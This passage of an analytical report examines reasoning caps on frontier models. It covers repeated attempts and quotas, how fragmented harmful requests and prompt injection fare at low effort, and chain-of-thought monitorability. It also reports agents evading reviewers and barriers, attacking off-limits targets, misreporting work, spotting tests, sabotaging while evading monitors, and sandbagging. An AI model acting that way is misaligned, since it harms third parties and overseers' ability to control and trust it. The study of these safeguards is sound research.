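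But on average, ten shorter runs slightly beat one longer run on all five benchmarks. Cutting the task limit on Terminal-Bench from 10 million tokens to 1 million would therefore not reduce the ability of a user who could run the task ten times and recognise a success. To restrain that user, a provider would have to set the limit below the length in the last column. On SWE-Bench Pro that length is a few million tokens, which many honest programmers also need. On HealthBench it is about 2,300 tokens, enough for little more than a short answer.

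The newest models gained less from splitting one long run into several short ones. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long run, but the test had only 12 problems, so the differences are uncertain. If the trend holds, it will become harder to make up for a task limit with repeated runs as models improve. The comparison left out both hacking tests, so nobody has shown directly how well repetition works for cyberattacks.

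On very long jobs, a single run can waste tokens. *When Agents Slow Down* compared agents with repeated independent sampling on tasks that score every submission, such as fitting shapes into a small area. Agents improved faster than independent sampling at first but more slowly later. For the agent Kimi Code on one packing task, this switch came at 38 million tokens. With 100 million tokens in total, three sessions found a better solution than one long session in about 82% of comparisons, and a better one than ten short sessions in about 89%. (These percentages are converted from the paper's chess-style ratings.) The paper suggests that an agent commits early to one approach and struggles to abandon it, so restarting gives it another chance to choose a good one. A task limit near 40 million tokens could therefore improve results for a user who restarts on reaching it.

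Starting again also throws away what the agent has learned. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), a paper on long automated research, describes an agent that used an old note on an experiment to improve a later solution. The paper identifies the main difficulty as keeping evidence that may become useful while showing each agent only what it needs for its next decision.

### One long chain of thought or many short ones

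Experiments on single questions are more directly relevant to a per-call limit, but their results appear to conflict. On a graph-search puzzle, *Let Me Think!* (2025) found that one long chain of thought always beat many short ones using the same total number of tokens. *L1* (2025) found nearly the same in mathematics when it took a majority vote over the short chains, although voting still improved accuracy by more than 10% in some cases. In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), several parallel chains totalling 16,000 tokens were about 22% and 47% more accurate than single chains extended to that length by two different methods.

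The results probably differ because the experiments started from different reasoning lengths. The last paper extended reasoning past the point where the model would normally stop, which can lower accuracy, so separate attempts were a better use of the extra tokens. The puzzle experiment used chains too short to finish the search, and repeating an unfinished search doesn't complete it. Its conclusion is that parallel attempts work only once each chain is long enough for the problem. On hard questions that the model has to answer in one go, a per-call limit should therefore do lasting damage if it is below that length and almost none if it is above.

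### What a cap still restrains

A cap is hardest to make up for when a task needs more connected work than the limit allows, when nobody can easily check the result, or when a failed attempt can't be undone. The full network attack in AISI's The Last Ones is an example of the first kind, since no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI can reset its simulated network after each failure, but a real attacker can't reset a company's network, and a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

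Smaller hacking tasks are much easier to repeat. Attackers and programmers both get automatic feedback, so repetition probably helps them about equally, and there is little reason to expect a cap to be more selective than it appeared in single runs.

Repeated runs are less useful for expert advice because the person asking often can't check the answers. On HealthBench, the best of ten short runs was much better than one long run, but a patient who receives ten conflicting answers doesn't know which to follow. The same should apply to technical help with a weapon when the only real test is in a laboratory. A specialist could recover much of the lost ability by picking out the good answer, but a novice would recover less.

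### Copies outside the provider's control

Developers can't enforce a cap on open-weight models, whose weights are public, and users of these models can repeat attempts without a quota. Repeating attempts can take little memory. In Galanti and colleagues' measurements, the 7-billion-weight model used 21.6 GB at peak when making eight attempts, compared with 73 GB for the larger model making one. Caparelli Piochi accepts that a declared per-call budget can't limit open models and suggests that their developers instead describe the effect of reasoning budgets in the published documentation.

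Someone who steals a model's weights can likewise run them on their own software without the provider's cap. The cap is therefore no defence against theft, and a provider that thinks its weights have leaked needs a different response.

Use by the provider's own staff and research agents is a less obvious gap. A company could cap the public service but run the full model internally, where it may have more tools and larger budgets than it does for any customer. That might be reasonable if the worry is misuse by outsiders, but if the worry is dangerous behaviour by the model itself, the cap has to cover internal use too.

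### Limits per account and organisation

Users can repeat calls and tasks, so a provider that wants to limit what they can achieve has to limit how many attempts they get. Suppose it allows 10 million tokens per task and 20 million per account per day, and a capped model completes some dangerous task in 10% of attempts. One account gets two attempts a day and has a 65% chance of at least one success after five days. An organisation with 50 accounts gets 100 attempts on the first day and is almost certain to succeed, so the provider has to add up tokens across the whole organisation. Users, or an agent pursuing a goal of its own, may also try to hide how much they are using, so counting in only one way is unlikely to be enough.

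Cutting quotas to limit repeated attempts also hurts honest heavy users. A software company with 50 engineers, each running four agent jobs of 5 million tokens a day, uses 1 billion tokens a day, the full allowance of its 50 accounts. If the provider cuts the organisation's quota to 100 million, the company loses 90% of its agent work. An attacker with the same quota still gets ten attempts a day, which gives a 65% chance of success on the first day.

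When a capped model can sometimes complete a task, a quota mostly delays success. The delay may be useful in an emergency if the provider needs only a few days to build a better safeguard. But the quota also stops honest users from making up for the cap by trying again, so the people with the longest jobs get a less capable model and fewer attempts.

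## Does a model that thinks less behave more safely?

Capping a model's reasoning to reduce its capability can also change how it behaves. A model that reasons less may fail to recognize that a request is harmful. It may also take fewer shortcuts in its work, and it leaves a shorter chain of thought for anyone to check.

### Harmful requests in pieces

Less reasoning weakens refusals most when a request hides its purpose. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) split each of 100 harmful requests into two to four fragments, none of which revealed the full request. They scattered the fragments through up to 64,000 tokens of text from books, then asked the model to combine the facts and describe the procedure. When the request appeared whole, the 15 models avoided carrying it out in at least 95% of cases on average. When the models had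 to assemble it themselves, that figure fell to 55% with no surrounding text and 42% with 64,000 tokens.

Fu and colleagues then changed the effort setting on gpt-oss-120b, one of OpenAI's open models. The table shows the percentage of safe responses to the fragmented requests.

| Text around the fragments | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 91 | 92 |
| 64,000 tokens | 12 | 40 | 63 |
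| Overall | 27.0 | 64.6 | 80.4 |

The overall safety rate for low effort looks slightly too low. Fu and colleagues tested three lengths, and the rates of 72% and 12% at two of them would bring the average to 28% even if every response at the third was unsafe. But more effort improved safety at every length, so the direction of the effect isn't in doubt.

To find out why low effort fails, Fu and colleagues sorted 900 responses from the smaller gpt-oss-20b at each level. At low effort, 72.7% of the responses combined the fragments without recognising the result as harmful, compared with 13.0% at high effort. The share that warned about the harm but complied anyway was 20.3% at low effort and 10.0% at high effort. The model could put fragments together, since it nearly always succeeded when Fu and colleagues split up harmless requests in the same way. They suggest that assembling a request and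 judging it may compete for the same limited reasoning, but warn that reading the model's reasoning can't prove this.

Unsafe responses rose from 19.6% at high effort to 73.0% at low effort. The automated judge counted a response as unsafe only if it fully carried out the original request, so these figures already allow for any ability the model lost at low effort. On these requests, capping the model's effort would make it more useful to somebody with harmful aims.

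Longer tasks might turn out differently. If refusing and being able to do the work are independent, then

harmful success = chance the model complies × chance it can do the task

Suppose a model can do a harmful task 90% of the time at high effort and complies with 19.6% of requests, the rate Fu and colleagues measured. An attacker then succeeds in about 18% of attempts (0.196 × 0.9). At low effort the model complies 73% of the time, so its ability would have to fall below about 24% for the cap to leave attackers worse off. A cap might reduce ability that much on a long network attack, but probably not on a request that takes one page to answer. Attackers could also split a long task into short requests, as they already do to get past filters.

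A developer could train the model to refuse more readily to make up for this, but it would then refuse more harmless requests too. Fu and colleagues tested two safety-trained versions of a small DeepSeek model. Safe responses to fragmented requests rose from 34.2% to 82.3% in one version and 55.0% in the other, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.6% to 41.2% and 36.4%, respectively.

### Attacks that reasoning helps to resist

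Wu and colleagues recount OpenAI's January 2025 claim that more reasoning made its o1-preview and o1-mini models harder to attack. Their own tests of 12 open models under forced reasoning limits mostly support this. In a test of prompt injection, where an attacker hides an instruction in a document the model is reading for someone else, QwQ-32B ignored the hidden instruction about 35% of the time with 100 reasoning tokens and 75% with 16,000. In a test of prompt extraction, where the attacker tries to make the model reveal a secret from its instructions, it resisted about 60% of the time with the smaller budget and 80% with the larger.

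Longer reasoning did little to make models refuse outright requests for something harmful. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every budget from 100 tokens to 16,000, and OpenAI had also found little benefit. Longer reasoning probably helped more when Wu and colleagues' prompts stated the rule the model had to follow, such as ignoring any other instructions in the document, because it gave the model more chances to notice and apply the rule. A plainly harmful request contains no such reminder. Wu and colleagues suggest that these requests are ambiguous in ways that longer reasoning doesn't settle.

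Longer reasoning makes a model less safe if an attacker can read the reasoning. Wu and colleagues checked the chain of thought for unsafe text, instead of the final answer, and found that a 14-billion-weight version of DeepSeek R1 resisted prompt injection about 90% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and less than 20% with 16,000. They argue that each token is another chance to reveal something the model shouldn't, so the risk builds up. If the risk is one in 10,000 per token, it reaches about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000.

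A cap would therefore make a model with visible reasoning safer in this respect. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google normally hide the raw reasoning, so a cap would help their models less. It would still help somewhat, because attackers sometimes trick models into revealing their hidden reasoning. A model that uses tools while it reasons can also act on a planted instruction before it writes its answer.

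Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, trained two small models, with 1.5 and 8 billion weights, to keep their reasoning to a requested length. On 60 jailbreak prompts, both gave more safe responses as the length rose from 512 to 3,600 tokens. The researchers also tried saving computation by storing the weights at lower precision. At 512 tokens, 4-bit weights cut the share of safe responses from 40% to 10%. Models this small are weak evidence about GPT or Claude, but the result is a reason to be cautious about combining a cap with other ways of saving computation.

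The effect of a cap on safety depends on what the model has to do to stay safe, as the table shows.

| What the attacker does | What the model must do | Effect of shorter reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Asks outright for something harmful | Recognise the request | Little change |
| Uses a jailbreak prompt | See through the trick | Less safe, in two small models |
| Splits the request into pieces | Assemble it, then recognise it | Much less safe |
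| Plants an instruction or tries to extract a secret | Apply a rule stated in the prompt | Less safe |
| Reads the chain of thought | Keep unsafe text out of all of it | Safer |

### Filters that need one sentence

A provider can cap the main model's reasoning without capping the separate classifiers that check requests and answers, and those classifiers seem to need very little reasoning. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to label conversations as harmful or harmless. Some versions learned from explanations averaging 300 tokens, and others from one-sentence summaries of about 15 tokens.

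Each classifier received an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when the classifier catches most harmful items and raises few false alarms. On standard safety tests, the versions with one-sentence and full-length reasoning both scored 0.841, and a version with no reasoning scored 0.832. The full-length version did somewhat better than the one-sentence version when applying an unfamiliar policy, scoring 0.878 against 0.854.

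A provider could therefore keep its filters at full strength during an emergency using very little compute. But Sreedhar and colleagues didn't test requests scattered through long documents. A classifier also has to piece those fragments together, and one sentence of reasoning may not be enough.

### Shortcuts and rule-breaking

A model may behave better as an agent when it reasons less. Sun and colleagues blocked GPT-5.6 Sol from looking up the official fixes in their programming test, but it still searched online for the answer on 9.1% of tasks at low reasoning effort and 68.2% at xhigh.

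High-effort runs are longer and so offer more chances to take a shortcut, but this explains only a small part of the rise. On the tasks that Sol solved at every level, it made about twice as many calls at xhigh as at low. If each call had the same small chance of a search, doubling the calls would have raised the rate from 9.1% to about 17%. More reasoning seems to change the strategy as well as the length of the run. Looking up a published fix is a mild offence that many human programmers would also commit, but an agent with the same habit could cause real damage elsewhere.

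OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers more serious misconduct. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on a set of difficult hacking problems. OpenAI then took some of the hardest problems and planted a second, off-limits target near each one, to see whether a model that kept failing would attack that target. Two other tests begin just after either an automatic reviewer or a barrier, such as an "access denied" message, has blocked the agent. The table shows how often each model misbehaved at maximum effort.

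| Misconduct | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get past the automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way around a barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked the off-limits target | 55.4% | 0% |

Sol also misreported its work on programming tasks about four times as often as Astra. When its search tool was missing, it failed to say so about ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose these situations to provoke bad behaviour and ran the tests without its usual safeguards, so the rates are much higher than customers would see.

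Both models ran at maximum effort, so the comparison shows that training can remove most of a kind of misconduct without any cut in reasoning. It is not evidence of what a lower setting would do. A provider worried about an agent breaking rules would do better to switch to a better-behaved model, if it has one, than to make a badly behaved one think less.

The effect of a cap on a model like Sol is hard to predict. In these tests, misconduct occurs when the agent fails or meets a barrier, persists, and tries something it shouldn't. A task limit would stop some runs before that point. However, a weakened model also fails more often when using legitimate methods, so it would reach that point on some tasks that it would otherwise have finished honestly.

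A model can think about a rule and still break it. AISI placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went outside the exercise, for example by writing malicious code for somebody else's open-source project. According to OpenAI, in a subset of runs that were especially likely to tempt Astra, it mentioned the limits of the exercise in its reasoning every time but often broke them anyway. When AISI ruled out internet use more explicitly in the instructions, the number fell to 2 of 500. That change probably reduced this behavior more than any reasoning limit could.

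Testing also gets harder as effort rises. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning referred to a possible test in 41.1% of samples at xhigh effort and 50.6% at max effort. Apollo gave little weight to Astra's low rates of misbehaviour because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use. Astra would probably mention tests less often at lower effort, but an evaluator couldn't tell whether it suspected them less often or just wrote less of its reasoning down.

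### What an overseer can read

A cap that shortens the chain of thought also shortens the best record of what a model is doing. To measure monitorability, OpenAI has a second model read what the first one wrote and answer a question about it, such as whether a planted hint changed the answer. The score is called g-mean² and in outline it is

score = share of real cases caught × share of innocent cases cleared

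A monitor that catches 90% of real cases and clears 95% of innocent ones scores about 0.86. One that flags everything scores 0.

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) found that models generally become easier to monitor as their chains of thought get longer. The pattern held when OpenAI compared Astra's results across effort levels. Monitors that could read the reasoning also did much better than those that saw only the model's actions and final answers.

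Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths, mainly because it writes shorter chains of thought, sometimes almost nothing, that leave out or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. The gap was widest at medium effort, where Astra's chains are much shorter than Sol's, and mostly closed at long lengths. It remained in a few tests. For example, when a patient's stated opinion swayed Astra's answer to a health question, the reasoning gave a medical justification that looked independent. A provider that limited everyone to low effort would move all its traffic to the shortest chains, which reveal the least.

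OpenAI also tested monitoring by telling models to do a real programming job in a copy of its own systems while secretly carrying out an act of sabotage, such as disabling the monitoring. Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors that read only the chain of thought, especially at lower effort and when it had step-by-step instructions. But Astra almost never evaded a monitor that was tuned for this test and could also see its actions. A provider that caps reasoning can therefore make up for much of the lost visibility by monitoring what agents do, and might use some of the computation that the cap saves to do this.

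Monitoring a model's actions is a poor way to detect sandbagging, where the model deliberately performs worse than it could. A deliberate failure can look identical to a genuine one, and OpenAI says that chains of thought help to tell them apart. A cap would make the two harder to distinguish because it shortens the reasoning and because people expect a capped model to fail more often.

Short chains are also easier for a model to control, which is an argument against shortening them. OpenAI tests control by asking a model to solve a problem while following an odd rule in its reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. For chains between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. In March 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, most of the models in a study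 scored below 10%, and OpenAI called the result encouraging. That reassurance is out of date now that Astra scores much higher.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide useful reasoning inside text that seems to be about something else, so if a harmful task needs reasoning, that reasoning should appear where a monitor can read it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But a cap has the least effect on those tasks, so a capped model could still do the things that overseers are least likely to notice.

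### Ability without written reasoning

Capping reasoning cannot reduce a model's capability below what it can do with no chain of thought. *Think Fast* measured this capability with more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks, including mathematics, programming and strategy. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on problems that take people a little over three minutes. This time horizon had doubled roughly every year for six years, and the median forecast was more than 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030, with wide uncertainty.

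Astra's time horizon without reasoning may already be longer than the forecast for 2030. OpenAI reports that Astra can do a much wider range of tasks without reasoning than earlier models could, and cites AISI tests suggesting that this time horizon has grown about tenfold. If it started close to GPT-5.5's three minutes, it would now be about half an hour.

Half an hour of skilled work is still far less than the 20 hours that AISI estimates for its simulated network attack. But an agent can chain many short steps, and when Sun and colleagues turned reasoning off, some agents compensated by making more calls. With no reasoning to read, a monitor can check only the agent's actions. An emergency cap close to zero could therefore be a poor choice, since it would remove most of the evidence while leaving much of the agent's ability.

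The design of newer models could weaken caps further, because a model that does more work per token loses less capability when a provider limits its tokens. Astra reportedly uses a looped architecture, in which the model passes through the same layers several times before it produces each token. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that they were alarmed, mainly because other companies might copy the technique. One critic in the article pointed out that reading chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI is fairly sure that Astra's greater control over its reasoning doesn't come from changes in architecture.

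### Cutting reasoning short and training for brevity

A provider can shorten reasoning by interrupting it or by training the model to write less, and these affect oversight differently. If the serving software ends the reasoning at 4,000 tokens, the weights don't change, so the model writes the same first 4,000 tokens it would have written without a limit, unless it is told about the limit. A monitor loses whatever would have come later, including any sign of bad intent, but the remaining text is as honest as before.

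Training a model for brevity, by rewarding it for reaching the right answer in fewer words, may teach it to leave out any mention of what influenced its answer. For this reason, OpenAI has committed not to train directly on the content or style of its frontier models' reasoning. According to The Decoder, the same concern applies to training that shortens the reasoning, because the reasoning might stop reflecting how the model reached its answer.

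Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested this on three open models with 4 to 8 billion weights. They trained the models on 2,223 competition mathematics problems, using three methods that encourage shorter reasoning in different ways.

- ThinkPrune cuts each response off at a fixed length during training and rewards the model only if the part that remains contains the right answer. Responses that are already short face no extra pressure.
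- L1 puts a target length in the prompt. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus a charge that grows with the distance from the target in either direction.
- A group length penalty compares several attempts at the same problem and rewards the correct ones that are shorter than the others.

To test monitorability, Lewis-Lim and colleagues planted influences in the prompts and asked another model, which saw only the chain of thought, whether the influence had changed the answer. In the test where the influence was the user's opinion, scores fell by at most 0.08, even when the chains were up to 70% shorter, because the models still mentioned the user's views early on.

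In the other test, a medical question came with a misleading sentence, such as a claim that most colleagues believed a wrong answer was correct. Scores fell by 0.1 or less for most of the trained models, but by more than 0.2 for the L1 models with the tightest budget, 512 tokens, on all three base models. For Qwen3-4B, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

Some of the shortened chains no longer mentioned the misleading sentence. With Qwen3-8B at the tightest budget, the monitor judged that the model had ignored the sentence in 40% of responses, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often kept the sentence but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion the model had supposedly reached on its own, and the share of such cases rose from 11% to 37%. A monitor reading them has no reason to think that the sentence caused the answer.

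The loss depended less on the length of the chains than on how far training had compressed them. One heavily compressed model wrote longer chains than a lightly compressed one, but scored 0.49 while the lightly compressed model scored 0.83. A provider therefore can't set a single token count that is enough to monitor every model, and would have to compare each model with its own uncapped behaviour.

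Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured faithfulness, meaning how much the chain of thought helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. It fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and training setting, mostly because the models' answers became less consistent. Before training, Olmo3-7B based its diabetes predictions almost entirely on the patient's glucose level, and its reasoning reflected this. After training with L1 at a budget of 1,000 tokens, its reasoning still cited glucose, but its answers followed glucose much less reliably. ThinkPrune, the closest of the three methods to a cap, shortened the reasoning of two models by 42% and 29% without making it less faithful.

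The experiments covered small models trained on mathematics and included no complex agent tasks, so they provide little evidence about an agent working for hours. Lewis-Lim and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree about whether length penalties reduce monitorability. One found that a penalty on word count had no consistent effect, although the models learned to cheat while reasoning in Chinese. Another predicted a reduction and confirmed it on toy tasks.

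An effort setting can combine the two approaches. The provider can change it instantly, like a cutoff, but the model responds to it because of earlier training, which may have included a penalty for length. Lowering the setting can therefore bring out the habits of a model trained to be brief. A cutoff avoids this, so providers that rely on reading chains of thought have a reason to prefer it. However, a model forced to answer partway through its reasoning may settle on an answer for reasons it never wrote down.

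Developers may be able to make short chains of thought more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes training a model so that its reasoning keeps the information that matters to its output, even when nobody knows in advance what a monitor will look for. Developers would have to do this before release, because there would be no time to retrain the model in an emergency.

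## Is it better to cap a strong model or switch to a weaker one?

A provider can also make its service less capable by sending requests to a weaker model, usually an older or smaller one that it already runs. Capping the strong model cuts its inference compute but keeps its weights, while switching models replaces the weights, so users lose whatever the extra training compute had added. The two methods can lower a benchmark score by the same amount and still leave users with access to quite different capabilities.

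### How training and inference trade off

Different combinations of training and inference compute can produce the same score on a test, such as 70%. A heavily trained model gets there with few tokens, and a lightly trained one needs many. Plotting these combinations with training compute on the vertical axis and inference compute on the horizontal one gives a curve shaped roughly like an L. Along the upright arm, more training no longer reduces the tokens needed, and along the flat arm, more tokens no longer make up for less training. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes the second limit as a cap on how far inference can extend the ability that a model got from training.

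Fernando Ruiloba Portilla wrote the MIRI analysis during a fellowship there, and it doesn't necessarily reflect the organisation's views. He grouped published benchmark results by training compute and compared how many tokens each group needed to reach the same score. On GPQA Diamond, a science test, one group needed 111,300 tokens, and a group with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. He calls the gap 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but those two counts differ by a factor of 14. On a test of reasoning over long documents, a group with a similar drop in training compute needed about ten times as many tokens. The groups contain different models, so factors other than training compute probably contribute to these gaps.

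If C is training compute and T is the number of tokens, his estimate of 1.4 gives

T_weak / T_strong ≈ (C_strong / C_weak)^1.4

for two models with the same score. Run backwards, a cap that cuts tokens tenfold is worth about a fivefold cut in training compute. The philosopher Toby Ord gives a similar figure in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, where ten times the inference often helps as much as 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute. (Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text.)

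That is a modest step back compared with a full GPT generation. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimate that training compute grows about a hundredfold between successive generations, such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, not counting better algorithms. By the formula, a cap would have to cut tokens about 600-fold to undo one generation. The trade-off probably doesn't extend that far, since Villalobos and Atkinson expect it to cover one or two orders of magnitude in most cases.

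How much inference it takes to replace training also depends on the task. For most language tasks, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that 10 to 100 times the inference replaces a tenfold increase in training. But when a computer can easily check answers and failures have minor consequences, 100,000 to a million times the inference might replace 1,000 to 10,000 times the training. They had seen this only in programming and formal mathematics, and had low confidence in the largest figures because they extrapolated well beyond their data. They named hacking as another task that might meet these conditions.

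Heavy inference can't fully replace training because a model can't reason its way to a fact it never learned. One estimate of this tradeoff for ordinary language tasks leaves out those that need specific factual knowledge or very concrete skills. Even without that problem, the better-trained model tends to keep its lead. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b, and in the MIRI analysis it scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token, but the smaller one gained more per token on some easier tests.

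Training can't fully replace inference either. Villalobos and Atkinson studied programs that play the board game Hex by searching ahead through possible moves. Larger networks played better, but past a certain strength only a longer search got them closer to perfect play.

The kind of training may matter as well. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, Ord compared two of OpenAI's charts of AIME scores. A hundredfold increase in inference raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times the reinforcement learning. If so, capping reasoning could reduce mathematical performance more than switching to a sibling model trained with much less reinforcement learning. According to the Epoch article, however, it is hard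 to conclude much from a few data points on charts without numbers on one axis.

### A capped Astra and its smaller relatives

Some tests allow a direct comparison between a strong model at low effort and weaker models at full effort. The table shows mean scores on 210 company data tasks from *Argo-Bench*.

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 51.8 |
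| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.6 | 35.9 | 43.6 | 49.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 19.5 | 28.2 | 30.7 | 36.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 5.7 | 12.3 | 13.1 | 15.0 |

Limiting Astra to low effort would reduce the capability available to its users slightly more than switching them to GPT-6 Sol with effort unrestricted. Switching them to GPT-6.1 Sol would reduce capability very little at the top effort setting, so switching to a closely related model may do little for safety. Luna's best score is less than half of Astra's worst. A provider with a weak enough model can therefore reduce capability much more by switching than by lowering the effort setting, which stops at low.

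The effect of a cap is also harder to predict. *AutoformBench* (2026) tests agents on translating advanced mathematics into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lowering effort from the headline setting made little difference to Claude Fable 5's performance and a modest difference to Claude Opus 5's, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash performed much worse. The Claude models were lowered only to high effort and the other two to medium, so the size of the cut may explain part of the difference.

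### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 is the closest real example of switching to a weaker model. On 9 June 2026, the company released one set of weights under two names. Vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5, and everyone else got Fable 5, which has additional classifiers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), these look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI models, and attempts to train a copy from the model's outputs. In the Claude apps, flagged requests go to the latest Opus model (Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of release), and the user sees a notice. In the API, Anthropic blocks flagged requests by default and gives a reason, but developers can opt in to having Opus answer them.

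At launch, Anthropic planned to weaken Fable 5 without notice on requests about frontier AI development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the original wording in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness by methods such as changing the prompt or adding steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. The plan did not involve a reasoning cap.

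According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling". Other critics worried that academics could no longer benchmark the model or trust what it told them. Anthropic backed down late the next evening. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), it explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because it has to withstand probing, while a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner, with few false alarms. Anthropic called the hidden safeguard the wrong tradeoff and apologised.

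The system card confirms the change. According to its 11 June entry, the safeguard for frontier AI development now triggers a fallback to an Opus model, and the current text describes the same open switch between models for all four categories. A provider that quietly shortened everyone's reasoning could expect a similar reaction.

How much did the switch take away? Anthropic tested Mythos 5 without its safeguards, alongside Opus 4.8, on four hacking tests.

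| Test | What the score counts | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Share kept after a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Attempts that produce a full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% | 10% |
| ExploitBench | Stages completed in attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 40% | 51% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets where the model finds a flaw and can use it to write to memory, or do worse | 32.4% | 18.2% | 56% |
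| CyberGym | Known flaws reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% | 93% |

Switching to the weaker model removes most of the ability to turn a browser flaw into a working attack, but very little of the ability to reproduce a known flaw. Defenders also need to reproduce known flaws, so a provider would want this result. It isn't clear that capping Mythos 5 would have the same effect.

The switch can happen well into a conversation. On ExploitBench, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after 27 turns on average. In the apps, Opus then continues the same conversation, so it may benefit from the stronger model's work. The classifiers also flagged harmless questions. The day after launch, Understanding AI's writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and got a downgrade, though this no longer happened a day later. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent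 organisations couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Still, Fortune (2026) reported that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5 in Anthropic's early data.

Anthropic still switches models, and now chooses the fallback by subject. According to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, biology requests go from Fable 5 to Opus 5, and requests for attack techniques go to the older Opus 4.8. Opus 5 also passes the riskier hacking requests it receives to Opus 4.8. It answers biology questions itself because, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, it is less capable than Fable 5 at the long research projects that could lead to significant risk.

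OpenAI did something similar earlier with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes automated monitors that send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking. At first, OpenAI notified users of the switch only in a test version of its command-line tool, but it promised notices elsewhere within days. Users can regain access to the stronger model by verifying their identity.

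Anthropic switches models for the flagged request and, in its apps, for the rest of that conversation. OpenAI at first applied its checks to whole accounts, but planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. In an emergency, a provider could move all customers to the weaker model. This would need no classifier and would cover requests a classifier would miss, but no customer could use the strong model.

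### The two measures compared

| | Cap the strong model | Switch everyone to a weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Stays, so short expert answers change little | Only what the weaker model learned |
| Speed | Fast if the provider has already built the control | Fast if the weaker model is running and has spare capacity |
| Reversal | Raise the limit | Send the traffic back, if the strong model is still loaded on enough servers |
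| Testing in that state | Often little at the capped setting | Release tests and usually months of public use |
| Cost | Fewer tokens, each at the strong model's price | Cheaper tokens, but more of them for the same result |
| Monitoring | Shorter chains of thought | Chains of normal length |
| If the limit fails | Users get the strong model at full ability | Users can spend more tokens, up to the weaker model's plateau |

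A shortage of servers could slow a switch to a weaker model more than software does. If Opus 4.8 took over at most 5% of Fable 5's sessions, moving everyone would have sent it at least 20 times as many. Its total load would grow by less than that because it also has its own customers, but a provider can't assume that it has enough spare servers. The provider could run the weaker model on the strong model's servers, but it would then have to reload the strong model before switching back.

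Switching models in the middle of a conversation also adds a cost, because the new model has to process all the earlier text again. A provider normally stores the results of that processing, but a different model can't use them. Anthropic credits its customers for this cost.

A capped strong model probably uses less computation than a weaker model that reaches the same level of ability. Villalobos and Atkinson found that computation per token grows roughly with the square root of training compute, so a model with a tenth of the training compute uses about a third as much computation per token (1/√10 ≈ 0.32). If it needs 14 times the tokens for the same score, as in the GPQA comparison, it uses about 4.5 times the computation (14 × 0.32). The square-root rule dates from 2023, and individual models vary a lot around it. Most customers wouldn't use that many tokens on the weaker model, so switching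 to it may still save computation overall.

The weaker model's main advantage is that people already know how it behaves. Testing a strong model at full effort doesn't give a provider the same assurance about the capped version, because passing a test at one effort setting doesn't guarantee passing it at another. On DeepSWE, for example, Sun and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 solved 7 tasks at xhigh effort that it had failed at high, and failed 12 that it had solved, though chance may explain these changes. Shorter reasoning also made gpt-oss much more likely to help with harmful requests split into pieces.

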